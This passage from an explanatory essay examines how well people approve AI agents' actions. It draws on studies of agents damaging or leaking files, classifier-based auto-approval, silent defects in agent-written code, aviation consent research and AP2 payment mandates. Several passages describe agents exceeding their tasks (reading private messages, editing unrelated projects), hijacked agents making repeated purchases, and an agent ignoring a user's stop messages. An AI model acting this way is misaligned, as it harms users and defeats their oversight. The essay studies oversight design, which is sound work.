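Prompts can also fail because they leave out information a person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or being open to such misuse. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Some reports involved both. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. Where it was clear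 whether users recovered their files, 40 per cent of the harm was permanent.

Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures and can't show how often prompts prevented one, but they do point to a possible gap in auto mode. Overwriting files was the most common harm in the reports, and most of the harm stayed inside the project folder, where auto mode allows most file edits without running the classifier. Users can often undo such damage with version control, but only if they had saved the earlier version.

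Zhong and colleagues propose a different approach, a system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's file changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It asks in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because nobody can undo a leak. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. Ordinary software lists what happened to the files, so the user can review that list instead of predicting what a command will do. But the method works only for actions that a computer can hold back, so it doesn't cover sending an email.

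People also did much better than Anthropic's testers in an experiment by Yan with 113 participants from outside the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action refused 59.6 per cent of those that went too far. The descriptions were few and in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, so it was worth paying attention. The comparison with 13.6 per cent is loose, though, since some participants may have approved a lounge pass because they liked the idea.

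Another group in Yan's experiment had an automated reviewer, which let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants refused 53.9 per cent of the excessive actions, slightly less than the people who saw everything, even though they got fewer and more relevant requests. A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive ones. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. But a system that filters out routine requests can't count on people to judge the remaining ones well.

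### Brandwine's case against routine approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks companies shouldn't rely on people to approve agents' actions one after another. He made this argument in a June 2026 interview, reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compares approvers to emergency room nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day, but respond less carefully after weeks of false alarms and eventually miss a real emergency. Engineers call this normalization of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal.

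Brandwine expects approvers to start well but says that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Anthropic's study provides evidence of the decline but not of the good start. If most people miss a dangerous command even among the first few prompts, rotating approvers or giving them breaks would help only a little. Approvers may need a different kind of request, or someone else may have to check the commands.

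Brandwine prefers "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show which person it acted for, and that person remains responsible even if they didn't approve each step. Amazon combines this with fixed bans on destructive actions, a cap on each agent's privileges, and narrower permissions generated for each task. He doesn't claim that any of these is foolproof.

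Accountability gives the person who deploys an agent a reason to limit it carefully beforehand, when careful thought does the most good. It can't stop a bad command once the agent is running, so the bans and privileges have to provide that protection. It can also be unfair to hold people responsible for something they had no realistic chance of preventing, but human approval has the same problem. The Next Web reports IBM's warning that keeping humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", because somebody who clicked "approve" can take the blame for a decision they never really made.

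### Whether auto mode is still human approval

Anthropic describes the classifier as a substitute for a human approver. The user still approves actions in one sense, because the classifier bases its decisions on the user's own words, and a specific enough message can unblock an action. But most actions run without the user having seen or mentioned them. Either the classifier infers from a general request that the user would consider a particular command authorized, or it detects nothing in the command dangerous enough to need authorization.

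Auto mode resembles Christiano's approval-directed agent, except that a separate model predicts what the user would approve. That model can't see the agent's reasoning, and it can only refuse an action, not choose one. But both are Claude models that receive the same request, so if one misinterprets an ambiguous request like "clean up the PR", the other may well do so too.

Auto mode is therefore closer to an action envelope enforced by inference than to propose-then-confirm. The envelope is unusual, though, because the user doesn't set most of its limits. Marta set her own, and ordinary software could check them. A new user of Claude Code accepts dozens of limits that Anthropic wrote, probably without reading them, and a model judges whether each command is within them. Users who want firmer limits can add deny-rules and ask-rules, which don't depend on the model's judgment.

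The envelope also guards against danger better than it keeps the agent to what the user wants. A practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Those edits were all within its access, and a classifier looking for destruction and leaks might have allowed them. Users would have to catch such changes when they approve the plan or review the finished code, and even careful reviewers can miss faults in code.

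Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its study suggests that an ordinary permission prompt is a poor way to do this. A plan or a list of the effects on the live system would give users something they could judge.

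## Approvers who look carefully and still miss the fault

An approver may let a bad action through because they didn't read the request, or because they read it carefully and saw nothing wrong. Breaks and fewer prompts can help someone who has stopped reading, but someone who checks and still misses the fault needs better evidence or more knowledge of the subject. A catch rate alone, such as the 13.6 per cent reported for Anthropic's testers, can't distinguish between the two because it records only what people clicked.

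### Silent defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people did before they signed off an agent's work. Its co-author Pattie Maes led the group that built the email and meeting assistants of the 1990s. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function and the participant decided when to hand it over.

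The researchers controlled what the agent produced:

- correct code
- code with a visible failure, which failed the automatic tests that participants had to pass before handing it over, with a comment explaining the problem
- code with a silent defect, which passed those tests but broke a requirement in the written brief

Participants saw each kind once per round for two rounds, in an order that varied between people. They were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

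In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges, and the silent defect made the code ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the brief might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39 per cent overall. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so asking approvers whether they are sure would reveal very little.

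The researchers also traced how far each participant's checking got, which shows where the 43 failures happened:

| What the participant did | Silent defects handed over |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but didn't recognize it | 5 |
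| Recognized the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |

Inattention is a good explanation for the six who ran only the required tests, but a poor one for the 14 cases in the last three rows. The 23 general checks are harder to classify, because a person who asks the agent to "check the code" may be avoiding thinking or may have no better idea. One participant admitted making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

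Programming skill seemed to help. Self-described beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Less skilled participants weren't correspondingly less confident.

Participants saw their results after the first round. Over 90 per cent went beyond the required tests in both rounds, and they were no more likely to do so in the second. But they recognized more defects in the second round, because they chose better tests and understood the output better. Practice may account for some of this improvement.

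People spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so people wouldn't necessarily have caught the other defects by checking for five more minutes. Successful participants also spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed the defect, which fits with reading and thinking. Software that judged approvers by how busy they looked could therefore mistake careful ones for idle. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

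A recent failure may have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, and some defects were much harder than others. Participants fixed 9 of 12 in the billing task but 1 of 12 in a timetable task. They still did better straight after a failure once the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but the researchers call this result suggestive rather than conclusive.

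The participants approved finished code, which they could run to see what it did, whereas Marta can't try out a message to a job candidate before approving it. Participants also had more reason for suspicion than most users have, because two thirds of the code the agent wrote was faulty. Both differences suggest that people approving real actions could do worse, although higher stakes might make them more careful.

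### Pilots who had to give consent

Aviation researchers had already studied approvers who were paying attention. Under management by consent, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a cockpit computer may carry out a proposed action only if the pilot agrees. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents, each with a different planted conflict, while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic controllers).

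The conflicts were of two types, which *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes in more detail. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It might break a regulation or require a descent to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in an unexpected way.

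Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, above all when the automation did more than they expected. The study's abstract gives no percentage, so its result can't be compared directly with the programmers' 39 per cent. But the error in the Revlon payment was also a failure of implementation, as were the silent defects in the programming experiment, where the brief was right but the code did something else.

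Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review for the US Air Force, explains why prediction matters. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check particular displays to confirm what they expect, rather than scan all their instruments. If the automation does what they expect and something else as well, the display they check still looks right.

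When a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which makes the old limits useless. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to follow the old limits. The pilot sees the correct runway on the display and often doesn't check whether the limits are still there.

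Olson cites a simulator study in which some pilots opened the page that would have revealed an error, and nearly a quarter of them still missed it. The page was cluttered with numbers that looked alike.

He also describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots using it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them, because they were less aware of their current altitude. When the aircraft climbed, some of them tried to work out what was wrong with the autopilot. Entering a number by hand gives a person a chance to notice that it makes no sense, and an agent that fills in a payment form removes that chance.

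Distrusting automation didn't help pilots catch faults either. In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that poor detection was associated with high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation. Pilots who trust the controller have less reason to question a clearance. The link with low trust in automation is harder to explain, but perhaps pilots who distrust automation use it less and know less about how it behaves.

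Pilots still have to make this kind of check. AINonline's *Pilot Errors Prompt FAA Alert on Controller-pilot Datalink Communications Procedures* (2023) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration told pilots to check before departure that every part of a digitally transmitted clearance had loaded into the flight computer. When a clearance loads only partly, the automation has done less than the pilot expects.

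### Automation bias, anchoring and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related problem is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees becomes the starting point for their own judgment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own view.

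If someone asked Marta what could move on Friday, she might name the team meeting and the lunch. If she first sees a plan that moves the interview to Tuesday, she will probably check whether Tuesday works and may never ask whether the interview should move. Automation bias would make her accept the plan because software produced it. Anchoring could have the same effect even if a colleague made the plan, much as one nurse's words prime another in a hospital double check.

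Over a longer period, approvers are also subject to Bainbridge's irony of automation. Operators keep their skills, and their awareness of the system's current state, by doing the job themselves. Once automation takes over the routine work, they step in only when something unusual goes wrong, so they face the hardest cases with less practice and less knowledge of the situation than when they did everything themselves.

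Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents, and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer." In their account, the user has to pursue their own goal while judging each step and anticipating its consequences. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so users come to rely on shortcuts. As they do less of the work, they lose the skill to judge it, and they may never acquire that skill if they use an agent for a job they haven't learned.

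In the programming experiment, more skilled programmers were better at finding defects, but people with more experience using agents were not, so practice in delegating is probably no substitute for practice in programming. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything.

The evidence that approving agents' work causes the decline is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment for their position paper. They rely on research into other kinds of automation, self-reports, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The programmers improved between rounds, but they worked for a single session and received feedback on what they had missed. Only a study that followed approvers for months could show whether they catch fewer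 faults because they have lost skill.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives its user a document to evaluate, while an agent asks its user to authorize a series of actions already under way. They also consider the objection that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that better tools would help, but point out that an explanation can be wrong and can anchor the reader's judgment.

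### How developers cope

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025 about how they supervised coding agents. The developers put in most of their effort before and after the agent worked. They set limits, agreed on a plan with the agent, divided large jobs into small pieces and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent work.

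Reviewing was difficult because they hadn't written the code. One developer spent a long time working out how to make a change as small as a font size. Every correction also meant another review, since the agent might have altered other parts of the code while fixing the fault. One developer still read and approved every line. More often, the developers relied on shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
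- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Yet passing tests don't reveal silent defects. Approvers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects also give up a check where they are least able to replace it. One developer knew nothing about the programming language Go, shipped a feature in it a month later, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

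Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. The interviews don't show how common these habits are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all used agents regularly.

### Friction and judging first

Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberately slow the approver down. The software might prompt approvers to say what evidence would change their minds, or offer several options instead of a single proposal. In the most demanding version, approvers record their own decision before they see the agent's.

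Judging first should reduce anchoring, because the approver already has an answer to compare with the proposal. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reports that these functions can reduce overreliance on AI. But Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that people like such systems less. People may also skip the extra step, as the Sydney nurses did with independent checks. Asking Marta a single question, such as "Is there anything on Friday you want to keep?", might achieve some of the benefit without making her plan the whole day.

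Friction also has to direct approvers' attention to what they haven't checked. Participants in the programming experiment went beyond the required tests more than nine times in ten, so a general reminder to check carefully would probably have changed little. Telling them that no test had covered refunds might have helped a great deal. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems explain what passing tests do and don't establish and point out untested requirements, but they haven't tried this.

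Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it by letting agents handle routine actions within limits and presenting related changes together. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but in Yan's experiment, filtering requests didn't improve people's judgment.

### Reviewing the plan and the result

Reviewing a plan, as Claude Code users do, is a good way to find what Olson and Sarter call goal conflicts. For example, Marta can see that the assistant means to move an interview she wants to keep. But what they call an implementation conflict may arise only when the agent carries out the plan, and a developer who treats the plan as a record of what happened won't look for it. People who approve a plan therefore also need to check later that the agent followed it.

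*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that could support such a check. Ordinary software collects evidence from the code or the log of the agent's actions, groups related items and links each one to its source. A language model then reads the result and picks out decisions that the user should verify. For example, an agent scoring answers in a research project might switch from counting exact matches to accepting similar meanings. The program would still run, but its scores would mean something different.

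In one experiment, Sun and colleagues used software with five planted changes of this kind, all of which passed the existing tests. Across eight language models and several types of task, organizing the evidence helped the models identify important decisions and find the relevant evidence in most comparisons. Sun and colleagues also tried the tool on five real research tasks, but they didn't measure whether it helped human approvers catch more faults. Showing people the evidence may not always be enough, since participants let five of the silent defects through after producing output that exposed them.

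### Measuring and maintaining the approver's skill

An organization can estimate how often reviewers catch errors by planting known ones among an agent's proposals, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. If a reviewer stops 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40 per cent, though with so few errors the true rate could easily be 20 or 60 per cent. The planted actions must not be able to run, even if someone approves them. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may lead reviewers to read more carefully.

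Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a manager could use the results to judge an employee's performance. Reviewers who know the software times them could also leave a request open longer without reading it.

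They recommend that people preserve their skill by regularly doing the underlying work without AI. This follows from Bainbridge's argument and is plausible given the link between programming ability and finding defects, but the experiment didn't test whether such practice helps people catch a larger share of defects.

Other recommendations are that employers share long reviews among several people, stop rewarding sheer output, and make sure the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving. An individual with a personal assistant can't follow most of this advice. Marta is the only reviewer, and she benefits from saying yes because it finishes the job.

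Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw a similar conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They found that users could intervene meaningfully only if they knew what the system could do, could see enough of what it was doing, and had enough control to change it in time. They therefore want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight with the user. For someone like Marta, that mostly means the developer, who decides what the approval screen shows.

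## Payment mandates that set limits in advance

Someone who can't check every action carefully can approve limits once, before the agent starts. This kind of action envelope suits payments better than most tasks, because ordinary software can check an amount, a payee and a date against set limits without inferring what anyone meant. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets an agent prove to a shop and a payment company what its user has approved.

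In spring 2026, Google released version 0.2 of AP2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away. It also donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its work on passkeys, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

### Open and closed mandates

In AP2, a mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorized an agent to do. Altering it invalidates the signature. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. The agent gives the merchant a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods, and gives the credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card details, a Payment Mandate, which covers the money.

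Either type can be closed or open. A closed mandate authorizes one finished transaction, such as a particular pair of shoes from a particular shop for $119. An open mandate contains limits on a transaction that doesn't exist yet. If the user is present, she sees the finished cart and approves closed mandates, which is ordinary propose-then-confirm. If she is going to be away, she approves open mandates, and the agent closes them itself when it finds something within the limits. (The first version of AP2 used the names Cart Mandate and Intent Mandate.)

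The agent drafts the mandates but can't sign them for the user. It passes each draft to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model. This software displays the terms, checks the user's identity (for example, by fingerprint) and signs. It can belong to a separate wallet or to the company that provides the agent. If the agent's company signs with its own key, shops must trust that it really asked the user. Either way, the agent must not be able to use the signing key, for the same reason that a bank's maker must not have the checker's password. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker.

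### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose on Monday Marta asks her assistant to buy a pair of running shoes this week, for at most $120, from either of two shops she names. She wants them for a race on Sunday but doesn't mention the race.

1. The assistant looks through both shops and drafts two open mandates. They allow one pair from a list of product codes, for a total of at most $120, payable to either shop by the end of Sunday.
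2. The trusted surface on Marta's phone shows her these limits. She approves them with her fingerprint, and it signs the mandates. They include the assistant's public key, so no other program can use them.
3. On Wednesday, one shop cuts its price to $119. The assistant fills a cart, and the shop signs a description of it.
4. The assistant signs closed mandates for this cart with its own key.
5. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to Marta's wallet. The wallet checks the signatures, amount, payee and date, then issues a payment token for this purchase.
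6. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the cart is the one it signed, that the goods are on the list, and that it is one of the shops Marta named.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart and takes the payment. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

These checks have to run in ordinary code, even if the shop uses a language model to talk to customers. If the shop can't tell whether the cart is within the limits, it can return an error that brings Marta back to approve the finished cart, and the purchase becomes propose-then-confirm.

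### What the limits stop and what they let through

| Attempted purchase | Result |
|---|---|
| A listed pair for $124 | Refused, because it costs too much |
| A listed pair for $112 plus $12 delivery | Refused, because the total is too high |
| A listed pair from a third shop | Refused, because the payee isn't on the list |
| A listed pair paid for next Monday | Refused, because the date is too late |
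| A listed pair with a pair of socks | Refused, because the socks aren't on the list |
| A $119 pair in the wrong size, whose code the assistant listed by mistake | Allowed |
| A $119 pair that Marta's assistant orders on Saturday and that arrives on Tuesday | Allowed |

AP2's date limit applies to the payment, so it doesn't prevent the late delivery. Developers can define other limits, such as a delivery date, but they have to specify exactly how software should evaluate them. Software that doesn't recognize a limit must refuse the purchase. That default is safe, but a shop that hadn't added support for delivery dates would refuse an order for shoes that could have arrived in time.

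Some wishes are hard to turn into limits. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the number of tickets and the price, but AP2 defines no limit for distance from a stage. The agent would have to list acceptable seats in advance or judge them itself. A mandate can also omit the product list. Marta's mandate would then allow anything the two shops sell for up to $120, and only the assistant's judgment would ensure that she got running shoes.

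The goods are also less well protected than the money. The wallet sees the Payment Mandate, which doesn't describe the goods. Before the sale, only the shop or a company working for it compares the goods with Marta's list, and the shop profits from the sale. The shop's main reason to check strictly is that the signed records could be used against it in a dispute.

Even a simple limit can fail if two programs interpret it differently. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the maximum for one purchase in whole cents, so $120 is 12000, yet one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. It doesn't state the unit for a total budget, and its example of a budget appears to be in dollars. A program that wrote 12000 for both limits might cap each purchase at $120 and the total at $12,000. The editors can easily fix this before a final version, but a similar misunderstanding of software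 led to the Revlon payment.

AP2 lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among its principles. A signature can verify that Marta approved certain limits, but the assistant inferred those limits from her request. The 2025 text of AP2's *Life of a Transaction* says more exactly that the user "approves the agent's understanding of their intent." If that understanding is wrong and Marta doesn't notice, every later check will confirm that the assistant did what she approved. In a dispute over the wrong size, the record would probably help the shop. AP2 is meant to supply evidence for such disputes, but others set the procedure for settling them.

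### Binding an approval to one transaction

AP2 binds a closed mandate to a cart with a hash, a short code that software calculates from a text and that changes if the text does. If the shop raises the price by a dollar after the assistant signs, the hashes no longer match and the purchase should fail.

European banks already have to bind approvals in a simpler way, called dynamic linking, under Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). When a bank or other payment company uses strong customer authentication (checking at least two things, such as a password and a phone) for a remote payment, it must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and generate an authentication code specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code, so if malware substitutes another payee after Marta approves a payment, the thief can't use her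 approval.

Article 5 doesn't cover the goods, so a shop could send different shoes at the same price without invalidating the code. AP2's closed Checkout Mandate covers the whole cart.

Binding also depends on the customer seeing the terms she signs. *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft web standard from W3C, has the browser display the payee and the amount in a way that a malicious web page can't bypass. When the customer confirms, her device signs those details, and her bank verifies them before it authorizes the payment.

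AP2's trusted surface has a similar job. In one of AP2's examples, a request to buy a pet rabbit for $150, the agent supplies the text for the confirmation screen separately from the mandates to be signed. Unless the trusted surface checks that both describe the same order, the user could sign a different order from the one shown on the screen.

Dynamic linking is harder to apply to an open mandate. When Marta approves hers on Monday, nobody knows the exact amount or which of the two shops will receive it. The EU rules do allow some approval in advance. A bank may skip strong authentication for payees on a trusted list the customer has approved, and for later payments in a series with the same payee and amount. It may also skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, until they add up to more than €100 or there have been five in a row.

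Marta's mandate would fit the first exemption if she had put both shops on her bank's trusted list. Otherwise the bank might have to ask her again on Wednesday, when the amount and the payee are known. The law firm Osborne Clarke thinks EU law permits delegated payments in principle, and that the difficulty is designing them to comply with the existing rules. It thinks regulators may eventually issue specific guidance.

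### Expiry, single use and revocation

An approval can also become outdated. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who uses a face scan to approve an agent's order for machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. Tsipursky argues that a material change should cancel the approval, and that the approval should have an explicit time limit even if nothing changes, which might be five minutes for a narrow action. Under his rule, somebody still has to decide which changes are material, whereas Article 5 cancels the code after any change of amount or payee.

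Five minutes is too short for an agent waiting for a price to fall. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the open mandates in its examples last an hour. Marta's mandate has to last until Sunday. If she sprains her ankle on Tuesday and drops out of the race, the assistant will still buy the shoes on Wednesday unless she remembers to stop it.

An approval for one purchase should also work only once. Under the EU rules, a payment company may accept an authentication code only once. AP2 forbids an agent to use an open mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. AP2 relies mainly on ordinary code in the agent's own software to enforce this. The wallet, card network and payment processor may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If that code failed, the assistant could order a pair from each of Marta's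 two shops, and each shop would see a valid order.

Some open mandates are meant for repeated use, such as a regular coffee order. They have to specify a frequency, which can be "on demand", but a maximum number of purchases is optional, and so is a total budget. With a limit of $120 per purchase, these choices make a large difference:

- Once a month, at most 12 times: up to $1,440
- On demand, with a total budget of $500: up to $500
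- On demand, with no budget and no maximum number: no fixed limit until the mandate expires

AP2's documentation claims that enforcing the limits keeps the worst-case damage "strictly bounded" even if someone manipulates the agent. For repeated purchases, this is true only if the limits include a cap on the number of purchases or the total spent. Otherwise a hijacked agent could keep making $119 purchases, each within the limit.

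Revocation is the least developed part of AP2. The protocol recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates and notify them of what the agent is doing, but it defines no procedure for revoking a mandate. If Marta changes her mind, she can tell the assistant to delete the mandates, but the shops and the wallet have no standard way to find out that she has. If the assistant ignored her or kept a copy, the mandates would still pass the checks until Sunday, and she might have to block her card.

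Summer Yue had the same problem when her messages failed to stop OpenClaw. Marta would be safer if her wallet kept its own list of cancelled mandates and refused them, whatever the assistant did. AP2 mentions that a separate trusted surface could manage mandates, but leaves this outside the specification.

### Choosing how wide the limits should be

Marta could have set narrower limits, such as one model, in one colour, from one shop, for exactly $119. The assistant would then have had little room for error, but it would have had to ask her again if the colour sold out or the price was $119.50. Or she could have allowed any purchase up to $120 from any shop. She would then have avoided the questions but left nearly every decision to the assistant's inference, much like the Claude Code users who allowed every command.

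Suppose Marta's assistant plans 100 purchases for her office in a year, of which five are bad. It buys whatever falls within her limits and asks her about the rest. If she always catches 20 per cent of the bad purchases she sees, narrow limits let the fewest through. But she might read more carefully when she gets fewer requests, so the last column assumes that her catch rate rises from 20 to 60 to 80 per cent as the limits widen.

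| Limits | Purchases she has to review | Bad purchases within the limits | Bad purchases made, catch rate always 20% | Bad purchases made, catch rate rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 20 | 1 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Broad | 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

If her catch rate stays at 20 per cent, moving from medium to narrow limits adds 70 reviews a year and prevents only 0.2 bad purchases. If her catch rate rises as requests become rarer, the medium limits are clearly best. The evidence on whether it would rise is mixed. Anthropic's testers did better early in a session, but filtering out routine requests didn't help the participants in Yan's experiment.

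Which purchases fall within the limits matters more than how many do. A good limit separates bad purchases from good ones, but a price cap does this only when a purchase is bad because it is too expensive. Lowering the cap from $120 to $110 would make the assistant ask for approval more often without making it less likely to buy the wrong size.

Marta also has to foresee problems before she has seen any offers. On Monday she might think of the price and the shops but not of delivery times or sale items she can't return. When the assistant shows her a finished cart, she may see "arrives Tuesday" and remember the race. She can also exclude purchases she would have wanted. If one of her shops sells some shoes on behalf of another company, that company may be the payee, and the mandate would block the sale.

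The assistant can help by drafting the limits, and AP2 requires an agent to repeat back what it thinks the user wants before she authorizes a purchase that it will make in her absence. But a draft that covers only the price, shops and date can anchor her to those limits, so that she doesn't consider what is missing. People may also be bad at setting rules in the abstract, as the participants who wrote standing rules in Yan's experiment seemed to be.

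Broad limits make the most sense when mistakes are easy to reverse. If Marta can return the shoes for free, the wrong size means a trip to the post office and perhaps a missed race. If the assistant books a non-refundable flight on the wrong day, she loses the fare, so it would be better for the assistant to find the flight and ask before buying it. The Euro Banking Association (2026), an industry body, recommends a similar mix for banks and their customers, with explicit limits on what agents may decide and human checkpoints for critical decisions.

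### Tests and use in 2026

Researchers have begun to examine AP2's security. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tests the earlier version and points out that valid signatures don't guarantee that the information used to build a mandate is trustworthy. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses the current version, which has open and closed mandates. Whether people choose good limits is a separate question. Answering it would require an experiment with users, preferably one that planted unsuitable purchases within the limits they had approved.

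At the start of 2026, agents seldom bought anything entirely by themselves. *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) described them as assistants that mostly helped customers search for and compare products. AP2's documentation still describes fully delegated purchases as something for the near future, and its sample programs use simulated payment companies. The documentation gives no figures for real purchases, errors or disputes.

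AP2 has competitors. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS expects that no single standard will win and advises merchants not to wait for one. The FIDO Alliance is trying to bring some of the work together. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*, the alliance's working groups started from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a system for recording what a user has authorized, and include members from Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Visa.

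If AP2 were widely used, its receipts would make it easy to count the purchases that the limits stopped, but not the bad purchases that they allowed. A $119 pair of shoes in the wrong size would produce the same receipt as a pair that fits.

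## Agents that persuade their approvers

Approval protects people better if they understand what they are approving. In a December 2023 talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed that AI systems should ask a person before taking any consequential action, and make sure the person understands the reasons for it and its benefits and drawbacks. The system might have to teach the person some background and even quiz them. Schulman's examples of consequential actions were large transactions and decisions that seriously affect someone, such as firing them.

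He imagined a future in which AI systems do nearly every job better than people, so companies, armies and governments have strong reasons to let them make decisions. He called the proposal a "leash", although the model would enforce the limit on itself. He thought a version of it would already be useful, for example when an assistant is about to spend its user's money. But he also called the idea "deeply flawed". Approvals slow things down, so people would face a lot of pressure to drop them, and regulators might feel pressure to keep AI systems out of jobs the systems could do well.

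Another difficulty is that the same system makes the proposal, teaches the person about it, and writes the quiz. Suppose Marta's assistant proposes moving the interview, tells her that the candidate is flexible, and then asks her whether the candidate is flexible. She will pass the quiz even if the candidate has already bought a train ticket. Her answer shows that she took in what the assistant told her, not that it was true or complete. Some programmers already use such quizzes. The blog post *man in the loop agent coding* describes how Geoffrey Litt has a coding agent write a short quiz about its changes to test whether he understands them. A programmer can at least check the answers against the code.

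### How a careful approver can go wrong

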